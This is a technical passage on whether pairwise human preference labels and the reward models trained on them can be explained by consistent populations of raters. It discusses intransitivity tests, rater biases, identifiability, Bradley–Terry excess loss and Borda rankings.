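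The developer has to study raters individually to find intransitive ones who cancel each other out. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) do this with response times in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. People usually take longer and make more mistakes when choosing between options they value almost equally. If cycles came from mistakes, each cycle would probably include at least one slow choice.

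Their formal test compares the two possible choices within a single pair. Let H(x,t) be the share of all trials on the pair in which a person chooses x within t seconds, and H(y,t) the same share for y. The data reveal a preference for x if

H(x,t) ≥ H(y,t) for every t.

The condition is that, by any deadline, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. Suppose someone chooses x in 12 of 20 trials. The condition may hold if most of the eight choices of y were slow, which makes them look like mistakes. If those eight were the fastest choices of all, it fails, and the method leaves the preference undecided. The result allows errors to have any distribution, and a different one for each pair, provided they average zero and stronger preferences produce faster choices.

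Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with lotteries. In the first, 60 people faced each of 20 pairs 48 times. In the second, 30 people faced each of ten pairs 20 times in a brain scanner. The method could establish every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these cycles, an average of 19% per person were intransitive in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the first and from zero to 50% in the second.

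One participant in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 lottery over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60%. These shares add up to 2.15, and the triangle inequality allows at most 2. With 20 trials per pair, the sum's standard error is about 0.17, so the shares alone are weak evidence of a violation. But the participant's response times revealed a preference at each step of the cycle. The method could in principle also find a cycle where all three shares are two thirds, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

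This is good evidence that some people have intransitive preferences, but I would not assume the same rates in preference labelling, where nobody has run the test. The theorem concerns the true distributions of response times, and with 20 to 48 trials per pair, sampling error may account for some of the cycles. Labelling also has a problem that lotteries do not, because fast readers may have different tastes from slow ones, and pooling many raters' times could then produce a misleading pattern. To avoid this, the developer would need the same rater to judge the same pair many times, and the rater would probably remember their earlier answers.

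A rater may also lack a complete ranking. Flanigan and Si model a person who judges by several priorities and cannot always settle conflicts between them. For each pair, the model adds up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if there is little evidence for either option, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. The person is in conflict if there is strong and nearly equal evidence for both, as when choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers. A forced choice records indifference and conflict in the same way.

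People often seem to feel conflicted when the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on two or more of the choices. Most chatbot prompts are less agonising, so the rate for ordinary preference labels is presumably lower.

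A small example shows how conflict affects the test. Suppose every rater gives three responses the following scores and cares equally about each quality.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| b | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| c | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose also that raters feel able to decide only when one response leads by at least half of the total points of difference. Between a and c, all four points favour a, so the choice is easy. Between a and b, four points favour a and two favour b, so the lead is two out of six and the raters feel unable to decide. They feel unable to decide between b and c for the same reason.

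If raters toss a coin when torn, the shares for a over c, c over b and b over a are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. These add up to exactly 2, so the raters pass, although none of them has a complete ranking. If something trivial, such as position on the screen, raises the shares in the two difficult choices, c over b and b over a, to 60% each, the sum is 2.2. This violation correctly rules out a population of raters who have complete rankings and answer from them. But it would be wrong to conclude that the raters' preferences are circular, since adding up the scores puts a first, b second and c third.

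Flanigan and Si also identify a false pass that better labels would not fix. Some priorities concern the whole pattern of decisions and can't be expressed in any single comparison. For example, someone might have to allocate two goods between a relative and a stranger, and care almost entirely about each of them getting one. When asked about one good in isolation, this person cannot tell which answer would make the outcome equal, because that depends on who gets the other good. The two possibilities cancel out, so a slight preference for family decides every answer. The answers are perfectly consistent, but a rule learned from them gives the relative both goods, which is nearly the worst outcome by the person's own standards.

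### Choices express preferences

Raters sometimes have little attachment to their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants didn't notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the response they had rejected.

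The swap came after the choice, so it doesn't show that the original label was wrong. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is more relevant to the test. Some of this disagreement must reflect real differences in taste, but if all of it came from random mistakes, equally common in both sets of labels, about a third of the labels in each set would be wrong.

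Random mistakes at the same rate e on every pair pull the sum towards 1.5:

observed sum = 1.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true sum − 1.5).

At the error rate implied by Wu's figure, a true sum of 2.7 would appear as 1.92 and pass. Even if every rater chose in the same cycle, giving a true sum of 3, the observed sum would be only 2.02. Equal error rates therefore produce false passes but never false alarms.

Unequal error rates can produce false alarms. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person who ranks x over y over z but makes mistakes on 5% of choices between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. The shares for x over y, y over z and z over x are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15 and so exceed the limit of 2. The sum exceeds 2 whenever the error rate for choices between the best and worst responses is greater than the other two error rates combined. That would be unusual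 if errors depended only on how close the responses were in quality, since the best and worst should be the easiest to tell apart.

Fatigue could cause it, however, if every rater saw the pairs in the same order and the easy pair came at the end of a long shift. There is little direct evidence that fatigue makes choices less transitive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of intransitive choices between the first and second halves of sessions lasting about 45 to 50 minutes. A labelling shift may last much longer, so a developer should still randomise the order of pairs for each rater.

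**Screen order** affects people less, on average, than the model judges discussed earlier. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that human raters chose the second of two randomly ordered responses almost exactly half the time. But that average could also arise if some raters favoured the first response and others the second. People can also show strong position effects when the options are identical. Wu describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason.

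If the developer randomises the order, raters who always click on one side pull every share towards one half, which makes a false pass more likely. A fixed order can instead cause a failure if it is circular, with A shown to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, as in the earlier example of a model with a large order gap. If more than a third of raters always click on the left and the rest split evenly, the three shares for the left-hand options sum to more than 2.

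Labelling guidelines tell raters what to value, so the labels may reflect the guideline more than the raters' own preferences. The guideline in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* puts correctness first. Annotators may consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the responses are otherwise tied, and they may record a tie if the responses are equivalent. Raters who applied such a rule exactly would sort responses by correctness and then by style, so their labels would pass the test regardless of what they personally preferred.

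The same rule can cause a false alarm if raters treat small differences in correctness as ties. Suppose a gets ten facts right, b nine and c eight, while c is the best written and a the worst. Raters who overlook a difference of one fact choose b over a and c over b on style. But they notice a difference of two, so they choose a over c on correctness. All three shares are 1, so they sum to 3. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the lottery data, where the most frequent cycles involved a series of small trade-offs that people reversed when they saw the combined difference.

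A tie option would reveal some of these cases, because raters could report that a and b were equally correct before considering style. Forcing a choice hides the tie and makes the test result depend on how raters break it. If they choose at random, the result tends to be a pass, but if they all use the same irrelevant feature, it can be a violation.

**Help from AI tools** makes raters agree more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that labelling with people, language models and retrieved examples reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, against 81% and 76% for people alone. The extra agreement may come from more accurate labels or from raters following the same suggestions. If a tool ranks the responses with a scalar reward model, its suggestions are always transitive and can hide a violation. Suppose the raters' own shares for a over b, b over c and c over a are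 0.9 each, while the tool ranks c over b over a. Once about 41% of raters accept the tool's suggestions, the sum of the three shares falls to 2 and the violation disappears. A tool that judges each pair separately could suggest a cycle and create a violation that was absent from the raters' own choices.

### Preferences do not depend on the pair or change over time

A ranking gives each response a fixed place, whatever it appears beside. Yet a rater may notice a missing source only when the other response has one. The artificial cycles described earlier, like those of Huang and colleagues, used this effect, with researchers choosing the deciding quality for each pair. A simple rule can produce such a cycle without anyone picking the quality by hand. Take these ratings:

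| Response | Honesty | Helpfulness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose every rater decides each pair on the quality where the two responses differ most. Between a and b, that is instruction-following, so b wins. Between b and c it is helpfulness, so c wins, and between c and a it is honesty, so a wins. The shares of raters preferring b to a, c to b and a to c again add up to 3. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what the developer wants to know. The test correctly shows that no fixed ranking explains the choices, but each rater still ranks the responses consistently on honesty, on helpfulness and on instruction-following.

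How the options are displayed seems to affect how often raters' preferences violate transitivity. In three experiments on choices between options with several attributes, *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) found some violations, but people were much more consistent when the display helped them judge each option as a whole. Labelling interfaces usually put two responses side by side, which encourages raters to compare them feature by feature. A developer could randomly assign some raters to see one complete response at a time and give an overall impression of each, then check whether the triangle sum changes.

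Varying attention can also produce a false pass. If, on every pair, a third of raters think about honesty, a third about helpfulness and a third about instructions, the share preferring each response is an average over three rankings, so the shares must pass the test. They would also pass if no rater had a settled view and each noticed one of the three at random.

Raters' preferences may also change during labelling. Suppose all raters initially rank a over b over c, then discover that a cites a book that doesn't exist and rank b over c over a. If they judge a against b and b against c before the discovery, and c against a afterwards, the shares preferring a to b, b to c and c to a are all 1, even though every rater's preferences were transitive throughout. If only a tenth of the labels on the last pair come after the discovery, the shares still sum to 2.1, which is above the limit of 2.

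Randomising the order of the pairs separately for each rater solves this problem. If the same fraction m of labels on every pair comes after the discovery, the sum is (1 − m) times the old population's sum plus m times the new one's. Both sums are at most 2, so their weighted average is too. The developer should also compare early and late labels on the same pair, because the labels can pass the test even if opinions changed.

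Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged stress, for instance from reviewing distressing material, may shift which responses raters reward, and that raters who work under the same conditions may shift together. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but no preference labels that show the effect. If the effect exists, it would cause a false alarm only when stressed raters judged some pairs more often than others. If they judged all pairs equally often, the shares would pass the test but describe what people prefer under stress. To tell whether stress had affected the labels, a developer would need records of workload, breaks and time on task, which preference datasets usually lack.

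The table lists the direction of error for each assumption and a design that could detect the failure.

| Assumption | Error if it fails | Design that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The same population judges every pair | Either | Random assignment, with one common pair for all raters |
| Each rater's ranking is transitive | False pass | The same raters judge all three pairs, more than once |
| Each rater's ranking is complete | Either | Separate options for "equally good" and "cannot decide" |
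| Choices express preferences | Either | Repeated pairs in both screen orders, with and without the guideline or AI tool |
| Preferences do not depend on the pair | Either | Random choice between side-by-side and one-at-a-time display |
| Preferences do not change over time | Either | Random order of pairs, with early and late labels compared |

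## What a pass leaves undetermined

If a pairwise preference model passes the check and all the assumptions about raters hold, some population of evaluators could have produced its predictions. The developer still doesn't know which population it was, or whether a single reward can represent it well enough to train a language model on.

### Many populations fit the same shares

If a model predicts a probability of one half for every pair among three responses, the population could be any of the following, and their choices differ sharply when all three responses are available at once.

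| Population | Choose a | Choose b | Choose c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One sixth hold each of the six rankings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One quarter each: b, a, c; b, c, a; a, c, b; c, a, b | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The difference matters if the developer can show users two responses and let them pick. Showing a and c gives everyone in the first population their favourite, but only two thirds of the second and half of the third.

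Three responses can be ranked in six ways. The weights on these rankings must add up to 1, so five are free. The three pairwise shares determine three of those five and leave two undetermined. With ten responses, more than 3.6 million weights remain undetermined.

Condorcet's population is an exception. Its shares add up to exactly 2, so every evaluator must agree with two of the three choices in the cycle. Only three rankings do that, and the shares force each to have a weight of one third. Pairwise shares therefore determine the whole population when they only just satisfy the triangle inequality, but determine much less about it when they are near one half.

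A developer can report a range instead of picking one population. The linear program that searches for a population can also find the largest and smallest total weight on rankings that put b first. In the example, that weight can be anything from zero to one half.

Bonuses don't remove the ambiguity. Bhattacharya shows that, in binary choice, the choice probabilities of evaluators who differ in any number of ways could also come from evaluators who differ in a single number. That number affects the value of only one option, and everyone values the other option identically. This follows from the single queue in the theorem's proof.

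Suppose the evaluators form two equal groups. With no bonus on response B, group 1 takes B unless A carries more than $1, and group 2 takes B unless A carries more than $2. When B carries $2, these limits rise, and two populations fit the same shares:

- In the first, group 1's limit rises to $3 and group 2's to $4.
- In the second, group 1's limit rises to $4 and group 2's to $3.

In both populations, half the evaluators have a limit of $3 and half have a limit of $4, so the share choosing B is the same at every pair of bonuses. Someone who chose B when A carried a $1.50 bonus and B carried none must be in group 2. If A carries $3.50 and B carries $2, that person chooses B in the first population and A in the second. A developer cannot tell from the choice probabilities which option the person would choose, so those probabilities are a poor basis for personalising a model to someone's past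 choices.

Bhattacharya cites earlier work proving that choice probabilities determine how the gains and losses from a price change are distributed across the population, even when they don't determine the population's preferences.

### What richer comparisons recover

People who like one long answer probably like other long answers too. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study whether labels can reveal such correlations. They use a probit model, in which an evaluator's utilities for all the responses are a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. The share choosing a over b is then

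p(a,b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / s(a,b)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, μ is a response's average utility, and s(a,b) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. If all the averages are equal, every share is one half, whatever the correlations.

For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations provably always fit the same pairwise shares. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With ten responses, the model has 53 free numbers after fixing the zero point and the scale, but only 45 shares to fit.

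The correlations affect choices among more than two options. Suppose a and b are paraphrases of each other, c takes a different approach, and every pair splits evenly. If the three utilities were independent, a third of people would choose c from the full set. If a and b were so similar that people who liked one liked the other, nearly half would choose c, and the rest would divide between the paraphrases. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example Debreu gave in 1960.

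Asking people for the best of three responses provides the missing information. Everyone who prefers b to c either ranks b first among the three or ranks a first and b second. So

share ranking a, b, c = p(b,c) − share choosing b from all three.

In the first population in the table, this gives 1/2 − 0 = 1/2, and in the second it gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The same calculation for the other five rankings recovers the entire population, without assuming normal utilities.

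With four responses, even this is not enough. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank the responses a, b, c, d from best to worst and half rank them b, a, d, c. In a second population, half rank them a, b, d, c and half rank them b, a, c, d. Both populations choose each response in the same proportions from every set of two, three or four. They differ in whether the people who like a best prefer c to d, which no question about a single favourite can reveal. The normal distribution rules out this ambiguity, so Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify every average and correlation in their model.

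The number of observations their algorithm needs grows roughly with n²/ε² for n responses and an error of ε, and they show that no method could scale much better in n and ε. But the guarantee also includes the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses. Since γ can be at most 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The proof therefore gives no practical guide to how many labels a developer should buy.

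In experiments by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, each model saw how a person ranked four items and predicted which of two others the person preferred. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the one trained on pairs did no better than guessing. On real ratings of jokes, films and sushi, the best-of-three model usually matched a plain logit model, which ignores correlations, and beat it by at most about two percentage points. They explain that some of these items are more popular than others, which leaves little for correlations to add.

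Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. When the goal was to choose two kinds of sushi that would please as many people as possible, the logit model picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two it ranked highest. The best-of-three model picked tuna and sea urchin, because people who dislike tuna tend to like sea urchin. More people in the test data found their favourite on the menu with sea urchin.

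### Ranked-choice training and repeated labels

Developers who break raters' rankings into pairs discard this information. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) keep it by training a language model directly on the best response, or the best few in order, from a set. One version of their method uses the multinomial logit, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets. The other uses a Mallows model, in which each step down a central ranking multiplies a response's chance of being the favourite by a fixed factor.

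Fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were compared with GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The Mallows version trained on the top two of five responses won 53.0% of comparisons, while the version trained with direct preference optimization won 40.2%. Most of that gain remained without the richer feedback, since the Mallows version trained on ordinary pairs won 48.7%. After an adjustment for answer length, the lead over direct preference optimization almost disappeared, at 42.0% to 41.2%.

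Ranked-choice training of this kind doesn't recover a population of evaluators either. Tang and Feng assume that choices depend only on one reward per response. If the two paraphrases and the different response had equal rewards, their logit version would still give each a third of the choices. The rankings in the experiments also came from a single scalar reward model instead of people, so there was no disagreement between evaluators to recover.

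Even best-of-three choices don't show whether an even split reflects lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that an even split fits three situations: everyone chooses at random, half the people always prefer one response and half always prefer the other, or everyone considers the responses equal and the interface forces a choice. They prove that anonymous labels on single pairs cannot distinguish these situations.

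Two changes to the labelling can distinguish populations that produce the same pairwise predictions. The first is to have the same people judge a pair twice, so that the developer can compare how often two people disagree with how often one person disagrees with herself. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these rates is half the variance due to lasting differences between people. Coin-tossers disagree with themselves as often as with others, so the gap is zero. In a permanently split population, two people disagree half the time but nobody changes her answer, so the gap is one half. The second change is to let people abstain, which separates coin-tossers from people who see a tie.

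In the gamble experiment described earlier, 71 people switched when they faced the same choice again. About 146 would have switched if their two answers had been independent. Under the formula, lasting differences between people therefore account for about half the variation in answers (1 − 71/146). That estimate is too high if people remembered their first answers.

### The cost of using one reward

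Suppose the developer knew that the population was Condorcet's, and still wanted a single reward. The best Bradley–Terry model, which predicts one half for every pair, has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). A model that predicted the true share of two thirds would have a loss of 0.637. The difference,

(2/3) log(4/3) + (1/3) log(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats,

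is the excess loss. Trying to fit some of the pairs exactly makes matters worse. Rewards that reproduce the shares for a over b and b over c would predict that 20% choose c over a, when two thirds do, and the average excess loss would triple to 0.170.

As noted earlier, reward differences sum to zero around a cycle, but the log-odds of Condorcet's shares, log(p/(1 − p)), sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, so none exists for these shares.

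This condition is much stricter than the triangle inequality, and it can fail badly even when the majorities are transitive. In the earlier example, 90% choose a over b, 90% choose b over c and 80% choose a over c. A population fits these shares exactly, but the cycle sum is 3.01, larger than for Condorcet's cycle. The best Bradley–Terry model predicts 78%, 78% and 92% for these pairs, so it has an excess loss of about 0.061 nats even though it ranks the responses correctly.

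A nonzero cycle sum doesn't prove that evaluators disagree about quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers evaluators whose attention varies from pair to pair, which scales the log-odds by different amounts. For example, if the log-odds should be 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c, but evaluators give the last pair half as much attention, its log-odds fall to 1. The cycle sum is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, even though every choice is based on the same reward.

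Dong and colleagues use the cycle sum C to derive a lower bound on the excess loss. For rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the shares, the excess loss is at least one eighteenth of the average of κC² over random triples, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. For Condorcet's cycle, the bound is 0.018 nats per comparison of two different responses, about a third of the actual excess loss.

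### Embedding loss and agreement cost

A real reward model can also lose accuracy because it fails to notice differences between responses. It first converts each response into a list of features, called an embedding, and then computes the reward from those features. Two responses with the same embedding must receive the same reward. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

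- The *embedding loss* comes from treating responses as identical when people have different preferences about them.
- The *agreement cost* comes from fitting one reward to the shares that remain after averaging over responses that the embedding cannot distinguish.

Their example uses Condorcet's shares. Suppose response a cites a source, b is friendly, and c has both features. If the embedding records only whether a response cites a source, it can't distinguish a from c. Two thirds of evaluators choose a over b and one third choose c over b, so on average a response with a source beats b half the time. Equal rewards fit that average perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the whole 0.057 nats is embedding loss. If the embedding also records friendliness, it distinguishes all three responses. The embedding loss then falls to zero and the agreement cost rises to 0.057 nats, which leaves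 the total loss unchanged.

Dong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbots' answers in conversations). They embedded the items with pretrained text encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, both for ordinary reward models and for direct preference optimization.

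The shift from one kind of loss to the other is convincing, but the minimum at an intermediate embedding size is weaker evidence of a real trade-off. If a larger embedding keeps all the information in a smaller one, it can reproduce the smaller one's rewards. The lowest achievable total loss therefore cannot rise with size, and any measured rise must come from how the researchers fitted or estimated the rewards. This result is not a good reason to choose a cruder embedding.

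Agreement cost also doesn't indicate irrationality. When every person ranks the same set of sushi, the shares come from a population of utility-maximising evaluators by construction, so the entire agreement cost comes from differences in taste.

### Which response gets the highest reward

When people disagree, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues derive this from the fact that the best fit matches each response's average win rate. A response's predicted average win rate increases with its reward, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

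The Borda result requires that the preference shares are known for every pair, that rewards are unrestricted, and that a best fit with finite rewards exists. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids the third condition by adding a small penalty on large rewards. A real reward model meets the first two only approximately, since it sees few of the possible pairs and has to generalise to the rest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to direct preference optimisation.

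A Borda ranking, which orders options by their average win rate, can conflict with majority preference. Suppose 55% of evaluators rank three options a, b, c from best to worst, and 45% rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to each of the others, but b has the higher average win rate, 72.5% against 55% for a, because everyone prefers b to c. The fitted model therefore gives b the highest reward and predicts that 63% of evaluators prefer b to a, although only 45% do.

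The ranking also depends on which responses the developer sampled. Without c, the reward model would rank a first. The survey's version of the theorem weights competitors by how often they appear, so b overtakes a once c makes up more than a tenth of the sampled responses. A language model that writes many paraphrases of c can therefore change the order of a and b without anyone changing their opinion of either. If the developer instead trains on the majority's choice for each pair, the reward model ranks responses by how many pairs they win, and a comes first.

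Raters can exploit this by misreporting their rankings. If the 55% pretended to rank a, c, b, b's average win rate would drop to 45% and a would come first. The false labels would still come from complete and transitive rankings, so the check would not detect the manipulation. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count.

Rankings also contain no information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of users lose one unit of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain twenty, the information raises average utility by 3.2 units, but the reward model learns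 to score responses higher without it. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Except for some unusual distributions, Bradley–Terry training does recover it when individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response.

They propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that predicted distributions, and ranked responses by a score near the bottom of each distribution, did so for 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

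A model that draws scores independently always passes the check, since it is a random utility model in the economists' sense. But it cannot represent the correlations between scores that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study.

### Separating disagreement from error

A pass identifies neither the population nor a reward that everyone would accept, but the check is still worth running, mainly because very different situations can produce the same scalar rewards. In each row of this table, every step of a three-way cycle has the same share, and the best Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses equal rewards.

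| Share at each step | Excess loss of the best single reward | Excess loss of the best population | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.150 | 0.218 |

The best population for the last row is Condorcet's, whose share of two thirds at each step is the closest any population can get to 0.90. This leaves an excess loss of 0.150 nats, which differences in taste among consistent evaluators cannot explain. Replacing that population with a single reward adds the other 0.218 nats. For larger sets of responses, a developer can calculate the same split by searching for the population with the smallest excess loss instead of the smallest average error.

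The two parts call for different responses. If most of the loss is in the last column, the model's predictions describe people who want different things, and more labels of the same kind will not make one reward fit. The developer could train several rewards, personalise the model, or decide openly whose preferences should count for more. If the loss remains even for the best population, at least some of the predictions do not accurately describe consistent people. In the last row, the three shares add up to 0.7 more than the limit, so at least one of them must be off by 0.23 or more. The developer should then check order gaps and labelling before drawing conclusions about what people value.

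If no population can explain a loss, something other than differences in taste is involved, though it may be the raters' own inconsistency rather than the model's error. But predictions that a population can explain may still be wrong, and without repeated labels, the disagreement they describe may only reflect raters choosing at random.
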